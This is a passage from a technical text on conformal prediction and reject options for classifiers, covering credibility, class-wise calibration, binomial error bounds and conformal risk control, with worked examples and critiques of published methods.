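Recalibration uses the calibration set to convert a score into a probability. Conformal prediction instead uses it to work out which labels are plausible for an input, and outputs all of them as a prediction set. The user chooses a level $\varepsilon$, such as 0.05, and the probability that the set contains the true label, called the set validity, is then at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

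*Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) gives the example of a patient with acute abdominal pain and nine possible diagnoses. At a significance level of 0.01, the prediction set contains five diagnoses. At 0.05 it contains two (an inflamed gallbladder and dyspepsia), and at 0.10 it contains only dyspepsia, which was correct. A simple reject option is to answer only when the set contains exactly one label.

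### From nonconformity scores to prediction sets

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set, and train the classifier on the training set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $A(x, y)$, a number that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly.
3. Compute the score $a_j = A(x_j, y_j)$ of each of the $n$ calibration examples with its true label.
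4. For a new input $x$, try each label $y$ in turn and compute its p-value:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{1 + |\{j : a_j \geq A(x, y)\}|}{n + 1}$$

The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above $\varepsilon$. The p-value of a label $y$ is the share of examples that fit their labels at least as badly as $x$ fits $y$. This share includes the new example, which is why the numerator and the denominator each have a +1.

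The guarantee follows from exchangeability. With its true label, the new example is equally likely to take any place when all $n + 1$ scores are put in order. Its p-value is $k/(n+1)$ or less only if its score is among the $k$ highest, which has a chance of at most $k/(n+1)$. The chance that the set leaves out the true label is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. (Conformal risk control extends this argument to other kinds of loss.)

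The argument holds for any score. Even a random score would give valid sets, though they would be useless. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that the choice of score affects only how small, and therefore how informative, the sets are.

The original version, full conformal prediction, adds the new input to the training data with each possible label and recomputes all the scores every time. It doesn't need a separate calibration set, but it is usually far too slow for a large model.

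Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, use a common score based on the class probabilities:

$$A(x, y) = \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x) - p_y(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $k$, not a p-value. The predicted label's score is minus the margin. A calibration example has a negative score if the classifier got it right and a positive score if it got it wrong.

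Suppose a two-class problem has nine calibration examples with scores of −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, so the classifier got two of them wrong. The p-values for two new inputs are:

| Margin of new input | Label | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Predicted | −0.65 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 0.65 | Other | 0.65 | 0 | 0.1 |
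| 0.05 | Predicted | −0.05 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.3 |

At a level of 0.2, the set for the input with a margin of 0.65 contains only the predicted label, so the system answers. The set for the input with a margin of 0.05 contains both labels at 0.2 and neither label at 0.4, so the system rejects that input at both levels.

Nine calibration examples are too few for most purposes. The lowest possible p-value is 0.1, so at a level of 0.05 every prediction set contains both labels. Excluding a label takes at least 19 calibration examples at that level, and at least 99 at a level of 0.01.

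### Credibility and conformal confidence

Two numbers summarise the p-values without a fixed level. Credibility is the largest p-value, and it is high when the predicted label fits well. Conformal confidence is one minus the second largest p-value, and it is high when every other label fits badly. The input with a margin of 0.65 has a credibility of 0.7 and a conformal confidence of 0.9, while the input with a margin of 0.05 has 0.3 and 0.7.

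A credibility of 0.7 means that 70% of the examples fit their labels at least as badly as the new input fits its predicted label. Neither credibility nor confidence is the probability that the prediction is right.

Gammerman and Vovk recommend trusting a prediction only if its conformal confidence is close to 1 and its credibility isn't low (below 0.05, say). In their example, a support vector machine misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 4. The conformal confidence was 98.93%, but the credibility was only 1.43% because the image fitted none of the ten digits well. Such low credibility is rare on ordinary data, because credibility is never lower than the p-value of the true label, and so the probability that it is $\varepsilon$ or less is at most $\varepsilon$.

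Artelt and colleagues reject an input when its credibility is below a threshold. They apply this rule to nearest neighbours, random forests and Gaussian naive Bayes, which models each feature within a class as an independent bell curve. They set the threshold at the bend in the accuracy-reject curve, where rejecting more inputs starts to improve accuracy by less.

The paper's p-value formula lacks the +1 in the numerator. This lowers every p-value by $1/(n+1)$, so the order of the predictions stays the same, but the guarantee fails. In the example, sets built at level 0.2 could miss the true label with probability 0.3.

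Their paper is about how to explain a rejection, so the experiments don't measure whether credibility ranks errors well. They added noise to 30% of the features in four datasets, took the inputs that the system now rejected, and checked whether an explanation named the noisy features. Explanations based on feature importance named between 18% and 58% of those features. In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) use the same reject option on the same classifiers, again to test explanations. Neither paper is evidence that rejecting by credibility works better than rejecting by the classifier's own score.

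### Why the order follows the margin

With this score and one shared calibration set, credibility can't rank predictions better than the margin. Let $m$ be the margin of a new input, and let $F(a)$ be the p-value of any label with nonconformity score $a$. $F(a)$ never increases with $a$, because the number of calibration scores at or above $a$ can't increase as $a$ does.

The predicted label has a score of $-m$ and the runner-up has a score of $m$. Every other label has a score of at least $m$, because its probability is no higher than the runner-up's. Therefore

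$$\text{credibility} = F(-m), \qquad \text{conformal confidence} = 1 - F(m)$$

As the margin grows, $F(-m)$ never falls and $F(m)$ never rises. Both numbers therefore rank predictions in the same order as the margin, apart from the ties they create. This holds for any number of classes and any classifier that outputs probabilities.

Many predictions can tie. In the example, conformal confidence takes only three values: 0.7 for margins up to 0.1, 0.8 for margins up to 0.4, and 0.9 above that. It takes so few because $F(m)$ counts only calibration examples with positive scores, which are the ones the classifier got wrong. With two classes, conformal confidence is one minus the share of examples that the classifier got wrong with a margin of at least $m$, counting the new example as one of them. Credibility has finer steps because it also uses the examples the classifier got right, but it can't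 separate predictions whose margins already tie, such as those from an unweighted neighbour vote.

The single-label rule does not change the order either. In the example, each level amounts to a threshold on the margin. The system answers when the margin is above 0.4 at a level of 0.1, above 0.1 at a level of 0.2, and at least 0.3 at a level of 0.4. Raising the level from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the system stricter because some sets that had one label become empty.

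Another common score is $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the label. With two classes, it gives the same p-values as the margin-based score. With more classes, credibility follows the highest class probability, and conformal confidence depends only on the second highest, so the two can rank predictions differently. In the section on neural networks, image B would have higher credibility than image A because its highest probability is higher, but A would have higher conformal confidence because its second-highest probability is much lower. A designer can get either ranking directly from the class probabilities, without a calibration set.

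### Empty sets with a margin-based score

With the margin-based score, credibility is lowest for inputs on the decision boundary, so their sets become empty first. In the example, the input with a margin of 0.05 has an empty set at a level of 0.4 because the classifier scores the two labels almost equally. Gammerman and Vovk describe an empty set as a warning that the input is unusual, and *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts empty sets as novelty rejections and two-label sets as ambiguity rejections. This interpretation of empty sets is wrong for the margin-based score.

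A novel input may have the highest credibility of all. With the sigmoid score from the section on linear classifiers, the far input would have a margin of almost 1 and a credibility of 1, so its prediction set would not be empty at any level below 1.

In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) make the same objection to all conformal methods based on the probability of each class given the input. These methods are most likely to produce an empty set when all classes are equally probable, which is when the set should contain every label.

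The level alone determines whether the sets of borderline inputs are empty or contain several labels. An input exactly on the boundary has a credibility of $F(0)$, which is roughly the classifier's error rate on the calibration set. If the level is below $F(0)$, no set is empty; otherwise, no set has more than one label. *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) reports results that fit this pattern. On a chess endgame dataset, its decision trees were wrong 2.6% of the time. At a level of 0.01, the sets contained 1.049 labels on average. At 0.05 the average was 0.959, so at least 4.1% of the sets must have been empty.

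### Calibrating each class separately

Class-wise calibration compares an input with label $y$ only to calibration examples whose true label is $y$. If there are $n_y$ of these, the p-value is

$$p_y(x) = \frac{1 + |\{j : y_j = y,\; a_j \geq A(x, y)\}|}{n_y + 1}$$

Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024) show in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* that the prediction sets are then valid within each class. They also remain valid if the class frequencies change, as long as the inputs within each class keep the same distribution.

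This matters most for rare classes. One dataset used by Artelt and colleagues covers over 50,000 pregnancies, of which 0.8% had a chromosomal abnormality. With shared calibration, the prediction sets could miss the true label in every abnormal case and still contain it in more than 99% of all cases.

Class-wise calibration can also change the order of rejection. Suppose the four lowest of the nine calibration scores, −0.9 to −0.6, belong to class A and the other five to class B. The classifier now predicts A for one input and B for another:

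| Predicted class | Margin | Credibility, shared calibration | Credibility, class-wise calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A margin of 0.55 is low for class A, whose calibration examples all had margins of at least 0.6, but a margin of 0.25 is ordinary for class B. The new order makes sense here because both calibration errors were examples of B that the classifier labelled A.

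It even changes some predictions. If the classifier ranks A above B by a margin of only 0.05, the p-values are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so a system that picks the class with the largest p-value predicts B.

The new order is not guaranteed to be better, because class-wise credibility measures how typical a margin is of the class, not how often predictions with that margin are right. In a difficult class where small margins and errors are both common, doubtful predictions can still have high credibility. Like separate thresholds for each predicted class, class-wise calibration also leaves fewer labelled examples for each estimate. With only four calibration examples of class A, no p-value for A can be below 0.2.

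### Scores based on distance or density

A distance-based score can make an empty set a sign of novelty. Take the two clusters from the section on linear classifiers, and let $A(x, y)$ be the distance from the input to the centre of class $y$. Suppose nine calibration examples are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 2.7 units from the centres of their own classes. Three new inputs then have these p-values:

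| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | p-value of A | p-value of B | Set at level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near A | 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A |
| Halfway between | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | A and B |
| Far from both | 101 | 103 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Empty |

Credibility and conformal confidence now measure different things. The halfway input has the lowest conformal confidence, 0.6, while the far input has the lowest credibility, 0.1. The far input's conformal confidence is 0.9, the same as the near input's, so a system that used only conformal confidence would accept it.

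Some distance-based scores cannot separate these cases. Gammerman and Vovk also use the total distance to the nearest examples with the same label, divided by the total distance to the nearest examples with other labels. Like relative similarity, this score depends only on a ratio, which is close to 1 for both labels whether the input is halfway between the classes or far from both. The two kinds of input therefore have similar p-values.

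Hechtlinger and colleagues use the density of each class, an estimate of how common inputs like $x$ are among examples with label $y$. They estimate each density separately, so a designer can add or remove a class without retraining the rest. They tested this on ImageNet with 2,048 features from a neural network. Choosing the class with the highest density was 72.1% accurate, compared with 79% for the network itself. Prediction sets built to contain the true label half the time had 2.7 labels on average, and about 25% of them were empty. The densities were therefore much less informative about the class than the network's own output.

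Density is hard to estimate when there are many features. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (2019) avoids this by training a binary classifier to tell examples of class $k$ from the new, unlabelled inputs. Its output approximates

$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_k(x) + f_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

where $f_k$ is the density of class $k$ and $f_{\text{test}}$ the density of the new inputs. The set is empty when this ratio is too low for every class, which means that the input is much more common in the new data than in any known class. The method needs a collection of new inputs before it can score any of them.

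Distance and density scores are less convenient as wrappers because they need the inputs or the network's features as well as the class probabilities. They can also rank ordinary errors poorly, as the earlier results for prototype classifiers and ViT-B/16 showed, so a distance-based credibility is probably better used alongside the margin than in place of it.

### The error rate of single-label predictions

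Set validity doesn't bound the accepted error rate. At a level of 0.10, at most 10% of all sets miss the true label, but the errors aren't evenly spread over sets of different sizes. With two classes, a two-label set is always right and an empty set is always wrong. If $e$ is the error rate of single-label sets and exactly $\varepsilon$ of all sets miss the true label, then

$$\varepsilon = P(\text{empty}) + e \cdot P(\text{single}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}$$

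Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, 2% of the sets are empty, and 70% have a single label. The error rate among accepted predictions is then (0.10 − 0.02)/0.70, or 11.4%. A user who takes $\varepsilon$ to be this rate would expect 10%.

The accepted error rate is above $\varepsilon$ whenever the share of rejected sets that are empty is below $\varepsilon$. In the example, 2 of every 30 rejected sets (6.7%) are empty. With two classes and a margin-based score, no set is empty when the level is below the classifier's error rate, so the accepted error rate is $\varepsilon/P(\text{single})$. Producing both empty and two-label sets at the same level requires a different kind of score, such as a distance.

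The equation is exact only if p-values use random tie-breaking. Without it, the fraction of sets that miss the true label may be smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the equation gives an upper limit. The equation also gives an upper limit when there are more than two classes, because sets with several labels can then be wrong too. *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) extends conformal rejection to many classes and reports reliable estimates of the error rate.

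The error rate among single-label sets is close to $\varepsilon$ when almost every set has a single label. When Gammerman and Vovk ran a nearest-neighbour version on handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.025$, about 2.5% of the sets missed the true digit and only about 3% contained more than one digit. The single-label error rate was therefore no more than about 2.6%.

A score that produces more single-label sets at the same level reduces this difference. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a score for this purpose that balances the number of single-label sets against the average set size.

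Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that a user can estimate the error rate on new inputs without their labels by counting the empty and single-label sets. If 20 of 1,000 new inputs have empty sets and 700 have single-label sets at a level of 0.10, the estimate is (100 − 20)/700, again 11.4%. In their experiments, the estimate became noisy at high levels, where many sets were empty and few had a single label.

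They also found that two levels can have the same rejection rate but different error rates, because the system rejects mostly two-label sets at one level and mostly empty sets at the other. They recommend using the lower level, which has the lower error rate. This happened with a distance-based score on a dataset of chemicals, where no level gave more than about 40% single-label sets. With two classes, a shared calibration set and a margin-based score, equal rejection rates mean that the system accepts the same predictions, so the actual error rates can't differ.

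### Correcting for a fixed calibration set

The guaranteed error level $\varepsilon$ holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A deployed system usually has just one calibration set, and an unlucky set can make the error rate higher than $\varepsilon$ on every future batch. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that earlier papers applied the single-label formula to fixed calibration sets without allowing for this.

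Their correction builds the sets at a lower level. For a calibration set of $h$ independent examples and an accepted chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, the lower level is

$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2h}}$$

With a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of calibration set, no more than $\varepsilon$ of all future sets will then miss the true label. The same reasoning as before gives an upper limit for single-label sets:

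$$e \leq \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}$$

where both probabilities refer to sets built at the lower level $\tilde{\varepsilon}$.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, $\delta$ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 calibration examples, so the lower level is 0.061. If 1% of the resulting sets are empty and 60% have a single label, then with 95% confidence the error rate on accepted predictions is at most (0.10 − 0.01)/0.60, or 15%.

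The paper's formula has $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ in the numerator instead of $\varepsilon$, which would give 8.5%, but the step before it doesn't support that numerator. This value is close to the average error rate over calibration sets, so roughly half of all calibration sets would give a higher error rate.

The correction requires many calibration examples. With fewer than 150, the lower level here would be zero or negative, and the system could never exclude a label. The correction is also conservative. At a level of 0.061 with 1,000 calibration examples, the share of sets that miss the true label is usually within about 1.5 percentage points of 6.1%, well below the 10% that the guarantee allows. The limit also requires the probabilities of empty and single-label sets, and estimating these from a small batch adds uncertainty.

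### Conformal, calibrated and uncalibrated scores compared

Johansson and colleagues tested how well conformal confidence predicts the accuracy of accepted predictions. If $m$ of $n$ test cases have a conformal confidence of at least $\lambda$, their estimate of the error rate among those $m$ cases is

$$\frac{n(1 - \lambda)}{m}$$

With 1,000 test cases, of which 600 have a conformal confidence of at least 0.95, the estimated error rate among those 600 is 50/600, or 8.3%. Conformal confidence therefore can't be used as the probability that a single prediction is correct. The formula also needs a batch of test cases, so it doesn't work for inputs that arrive one at a time.

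They compared this estimate with the average class probability of the accepted predictions, both before and after Platt scaling. The classifiers were decision trees and random forests on ten two-class datasets with 522 to 3,196 examples. They repeated each test 100 times with a new random split and rejected from 10% to 90% of the cases. They also estimated precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, by calibrating only on cases that the classifier predicted as positive. The average differences between estimated and actual values, in percentage points, were:

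| Basis of the estimate | Accuracy, trees | Accuracy, forests | Precision, trees | Precision, forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated probabilities | 10.6 | 4.6 | 20.0 | 8.6 |
| Platt scaling | 1.1 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Conformal confidence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Accuracy estimates from uncalibrated trees could be far too high. On a credit dataset, with 90% of cases rejected, their estimated accuracy was 100%, but their actual accuracy was 77.0%. For the cases that conformal prediction accepted, the estimated accuracy was 77.3% and the actual accuracy was 78.3%.

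A user would see larger differences than these on a single batch, because Johansson and colleagues averaged over the 100 repetitions before comparing the estimates with the actual values. At 50% rejection, their smallest dataset leaves about 65 accepted cases in each test set. With an accuracy of 85%, chance alone would typically move the measured accuracy by more than 4 percentage points.

The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, the error rate among calibration examples with margins above the same threshold. With two classes, the conformal estimate is almost the same as this error rate, so the baseline would probably have worked about as well. Some of the advantage on precision may also come from calibrating only on predicted positives, which is also possible with Platt scaling.

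Better estimates didn't lead to better selection. With half of the cases rejected, the forests' actual accuracy was 91.8% without calibration, 91.6% with Platt scaling and 91.2% with conformal confidence. With 90% rejected, the figures were 96.0%, 94.4% and 95.3%. The uncalibrated forests had the advantage of training on 50% more examples, because the others had to set aside a third of their training data for calibration. Having to set data aside is a disadvantage of a wrapper when labelled data are scarce.

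### Bounding the error rate of the sets that are used

The single-label formula estimates the error rate among accepted predictions at a chosen level. In InfoSP, a method by Gazin and colleagues, the user instead sets a limit $\alpha$ on the share of reported sets that are wrong, and the method finds the level. The user also defines which sets are informative enough to report, for example those with at most one label.

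For each of $m$ new inputs, InfoSP finds the lowest level at which its prediction set becomes informative. If only sets with at most one label count as informative, this level is the second-largest p-value, which equals one minus the conformal confidence. InfoSP then finds the largest $s$ for which at least $s$ inputs have a level of $\alpha s/m$ or less. It reports those inputs and builds their sets at level $\alpha s/m$.

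Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, the limit is 10%, and the largest number that qualifies is 600, with values of 0.06 or less. At a level of 0.06, we expect at most 60 of the 1,000 sets to miss the true label. Even if all 60 were among the 600 reported, the error rate would be 10%. The bound applies to the average over repeated batches, so a single batch can exceed it. Empty sets count as errors. With a margin-based score and shared calibration, InfoSP accepts the inputs with the largest margins, so it sets the threshold without changing the ranking.

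InfoSP can be too cautious when few inputs have informative sets, because $s/m$ is then small and the level is very low. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the estimated class probabilities to choose which inputs to report and which set to give each. The calibration set then determines how strict the choice must be to keep the error rate under the limit. In the paper's experiments, this method reported substantially more useful sets than the alternatives.

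If only single labels count as informative, the rule reduces to a threshold on the highest class probability, and this threshold is never stricter than $1 - \alpha$. Suppose the error limit is 10%, but the classifier is overconfident and its predictions with probabilities above 0.9 are wrong 15% of the time. The method will then normally report nothing, even if a threshold of 0.99 would have met the limit. Recalibrating the probabilities first should prevent this.

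One version of the method, OGInfoSP-Cal, sets its threshold from the calibration set alone, so it can accept or reject each input as it arrives, unlike InfoSP and the estimate from Johansson and colleagues.

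## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A designer can also bound the error rate among accepted predictions without building prediction sets, by counting the errors among the calibration examples accepted at a given threshold and adding an allowance for chance. This works with any certainty score, calibrated or not.

### The binomial bound

Suppose a designer fixes a threshold before looking at the calibration set. The threshold accepts $n$ calibration examples, and $k$ of those predictions are wrong. If the examples are independent draws, the upper limit on the true accepted error rate at confidence $1-\delta$ is the rate $b$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

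$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

With no errors, the left side is $(1-b)^n$, so $b = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence therefore requires at least 299 accepted examples if none are errors, 473 if one is, and about 1,050 if five are. The certified rate can be well above the observed rate. For example, five errors in 500 accepted examples is an observed rate of 1%, but the certified upper bound is about 2.1%.

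### Searching for the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use this bound to choose the threshold. The user supplies a trained classifier, a certainty score, a limit on the accepted error rate, and $\delta$. With $m$ calibration examples, the procedure is a binary search:

1. Sort the examples by score and put the threshold in the middle of the list.
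2. Count the accepted examples and their errors, and compute the binomial bound with $\delta / \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
3. If the bound is below the limit, move the threshold halfway down the remaining range to accept more inputs. Otherwise, move it halfway up.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ tests.

The published algorithm returns the last threshold it tries, even if that one failed the test. A user should instead keep the lowest threshold that passed.

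Step 2 uses a smaller $\delta$ because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one with too high an error rate passes by chance. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an artificial case that shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the limit is 5%, there are 100 calibration examples, and every candidate rule has a true error rate of 10%. If a rule passes when it makes four errors or fewer, each rule has a 2.4% chance of passing. With 100 such rules whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 91%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same examples, so their errors are far from independent and the real effect is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

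The correction requires relatively few extra examples because the binary search makes so few tests. With 5,000 calibration examples, it makes 13 tests, and certifying a 1% error rate at 95% confidence takes 554 accepted examples without an error, compared with 299 without the correction. Testing all 5,000 possible thresholds and dividing $\delta$ equally among them would take 1,146.

However, the proof has a gap, because it treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance when each one depends on the results of the earlier tests. This does not matter if the true accepted error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises, because the search can then go wrong at no more than 13 thresholds, which the true error curve determines in advance. If the rate goes up and down, the search can follow many different sequences of thresholds, and dividing $\delta$ by 13 may not be enough.

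*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative that avoids this problem and needs no correction. The designer lists the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strict to lenient, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The order must not depend on the calibration data. A very strict starting threshold accepts too few examples to pass. With a 1% limit, for example, the procedure stops immediately if the first threshold accepts only 200 examples. Starting from several points solves this, but $\delta$ must then be divided among them.

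### Results on image classifiers

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their search with the softmax score and $\delta = 0.001$. They used about 5,000 calibration images for each CIFAR dataset and 25,000 for ImageNet, and test sets of the same sizes.

| Network and dataset | Limit | Test error of accepted predictions | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
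| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.13% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 5% | 4.46% | 42.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |

The test error rates all stayed under the limits, but the certified bounds in the paper are too low for 99.9% confidence. In the first row, 3,911 calibration images passed the threshold and 31 of them were misclassified. The paper gives a bound of 0.99%, but at that true error rate, 31 or fewer errors would occur about 12% of the time, not the 0.1% that 99.9% confidence allows. The binomial formula gives a bound of about 1.3% for a single threshold at this confidence, and about 1.5% after dividing $\delta$ among 13 tests. The correct bound would therefore have required a stricter threshold, with coverage below 78.6%.

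### When a stricter threshold makes more errors

Raising a threshold removes the least certain of the accepted predictions. If the removed predictions are wrong less often than the rest, the error rate among accepted predictions goes up, as it did for the ten predictions in the first section.

This is a problem for conformal risk control, which chooses the least cautious setting at which the total calibration loss plus one, divided by $n + 1$, is at most the limit $\alpha$. Its proof requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any example. Raising a rejection threshold doesn't meet this requirement, unlike enlarging a prediction set, which can't make the set newly miss the true label.

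*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) assigns a loss of 0 to an accepted right answer, 1 to an accepted wrong answer and $\alpha$ to a rejection. If coverage is $c$ and the error rate among accepted answers is $e$, the average loss is $ec + \alpha(1-c)$, which is at most $\alpha$ exactly when $e \leq \alpha$. Rejecting more answers can raise or lower the average loss, because a rejected right answer's loss rises from 0 to $\alpha$, while a rejected wrong answer's loss falls from 1 to $\alpha$.

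The procedure takes the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate on accepted calibration examples is at most $\alpha$, with no allowance for chance. If the new example and its label were added to the calibration set, the threshold chosen on all $n + 1$ examples would keep their average loss within $\alpha$, and by exchangeability the new example's expected loss would also be within $\alpha$. The actual threshold is chosen on only $n$ examples, so how far the expected loss can exceed $\alpha$ depends on the procedure's stability, meaning how far a single example can move the threshold.

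Let $K$ be the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when any one example is left out. Only examples that the threshold moves past change their loss. There are at most $2K$ of them, and each changes by at most $\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$. Averaging over all $n + 1$ examples gives

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}) \;\leq\; \alpha + \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

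where $c$ is the probability of acceptance. The paper's formula leaves out the factor $1/c$. The factor is necessary because the loss is an average over all inputs, and any excess comes entirely from the accepted ones.

A poor ranking makes $K$ large. Suppose predictions near the threshold are wrong with probability $p$. Each further prediction the system accepts then adds, on average, $p - \alpha$ errors beyond what the limit allows. Leaving out one example changes the difference between actual and allowed errors by less than one, so the threshold moves by roughly $1/(p-\alpha)$ places at most. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and a good ranking, $p$ might be 0.5, which gives 2.5 places. With a score that barely separates right from wrong predictions, $p$ might be 0.12, which gives 50. For 1,000 calibration examples, the correction before dividing by coverage is then 0.45 percentage points in the first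 case and 9 in the second. $K$ can also be large if the error curve comes close to the limit at two very different coverages, because leaving out one example may then move the threshold from one to the other.

Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-152, the softmax score, 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error limit, over 100 resamplings. The estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on accepted images from very slightly below 90% to slightly above. Learn then Test, set to 90% confidence, was much more conservative and its results varied more. The correction was estimated by resampling the calibration set. There is no proof yet that such an estimate is large enough, so the corrected procedure is not strictly guaranteed to meet the error limit.

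Aldirawi and colleagues offer a correction that needs no estimate. For $m$ candidate settings and losses between 0 and 1, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}}$$

With 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, this is 5.6 percentage points, over half of a 10% limit. With 10,000 examples, it is 1.8 points. They also prove that, without further assumptions, the excess for this kind of selection rule can be of order $\sqrt{\log m / n}$. The much smaller correction on ImageNet was possible because the softmax score ranked the images reasonably well.

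### On average, or for the calibration set in use

Angelopoulos's bound holds on average over possible calibration sets. The binomial bound and Learn then Test give a stronger guarantee, that at most a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets produce a threshold whose error rate is too high. As with prediction sets, a system that is calibrated only once usually needs the stronger guarantee.

Suppose a fixed threshold accepts 1,000 calibration examples and the error limit is 10%. An average guarantee allows close to 100 errors among them, while the stricter binomial bound at 95% confidence allows only about 84.

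Aldirawi and colleagues measured how often the loss exceeds the limit when only its average is guaranteed. They tuned an object detector on 2,500 images of everyday scenes from COCO, using a loss that penalised both missed objects and too many detections. Over 3,000 random splits, ordinary conformal risk control had an average loss close to the target of 0.33, but the test loss exceeded the target in about 48% of the splits. Some of these excesses were only noise from the 800 test images. With the correction, the share of splits above the target fell to about 1%, and the average number of detections per image rose from 5.1 to 8.7.

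*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) presents one version of its method for each kind of guarantee. The user sets a minimum coverage and an error limit. One threshold decides which inputs to accept, and a second decides how many labels to output for each accepted input. The system meets the error limit by adding labels rather than rejecting more inputs, so the loss cannot rise as the second threshold becomes more cautious.

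Selection can break exchangeability if the acceptance threshold comes from the calibration examples alone, because the new input then has no part in setting it. The first version, SCRC-T, therefore sets the acceptance threshold using the new input's score as well, which can be computed without a label. All $n + 1$ examples then contribute to the threshold in the same way, so the accepted ones remain exchangeable and the error limit holds on average. However, the system has to recompute the thresholds for every new input.

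SCRC-I computes both thresholds once. It subtracts an allowance for chance from the observed coverage and adds another to the observed share of accepted errors. This gives a high-probability guarantee for independent draws. Xu and colleagues report that the two versions performed almost identically, but their figures for SCRC-I don't fit its formula. With 10,000 calibration images, 70% coverage, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, the formula requires an observed error rate below about 7.7%, while the paper reports 9.6% on CIFAR-10. The experiments probably used a smaller allowance than the proof requires, so the stronger guarantee is likely to reduce performance more than the reported results suggest.

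They also propose trying several acceptance thresholds and keeping the one that gives the smallest prediction sets. They note that the average guarantee doesn't cover a threshold chosen this way.

### Certifying error, coverage and usefulness together

A system can meet a bound on errors alone by almost never answering. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) presents a method that jointly certifies an upper limit on the accepted loss, a lower limit on coverage, and a lower limit on utility, which is the value of the answers minus the penalty for rejections. The method checks every combination of settings on a grid and chooses the one with the highest guaranteed utility among those that meet the first two limits. If none does, it returns "infeasible". The guarantee holds with high probability across the whole search.

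The bound uses the observed variance of the losses, which helps when coverage is low. If the system answers at least a share $\pi$ of inputs, the allowance for chance grows mainly as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, compared with $1/\pi$ for a standard bound that uses only the range of the losses. At 1% coverage, these factors are 10 and 100. Even so, the method needs about 32,000 labelled examples to certify 1% coverage with 35 combinations and 95% confidence.

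On COCO, with the share of wrongly labelled pixels as the loss and a 10% limit on it, the method certified a median coverage of 22.1%, while the standard bound certified none. On ADE20K, another collection of labelled scenes, the standard bound certified more coverage than the method did, by 4.3 and 10.7 percentage points for the two networks tested. Yu and Liu had 1,500 calibration images for ADE20K, fewer than the 2,712 their theorem requires.

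For plain right-or-wrong answers, the binomial bound is still better. With 33,000 calibration examples, 35 combinations and a 5% error limit, Yu and Liu's test needs about 610 accepted examples without an error, while the binomial bound, with $\delta$ divided among the same 35 combinations, needs 128. Their method is more useful for graded losses such as the share of wrong pixels, where the binomial bound doesn't apply.

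### What a poor ranking costs

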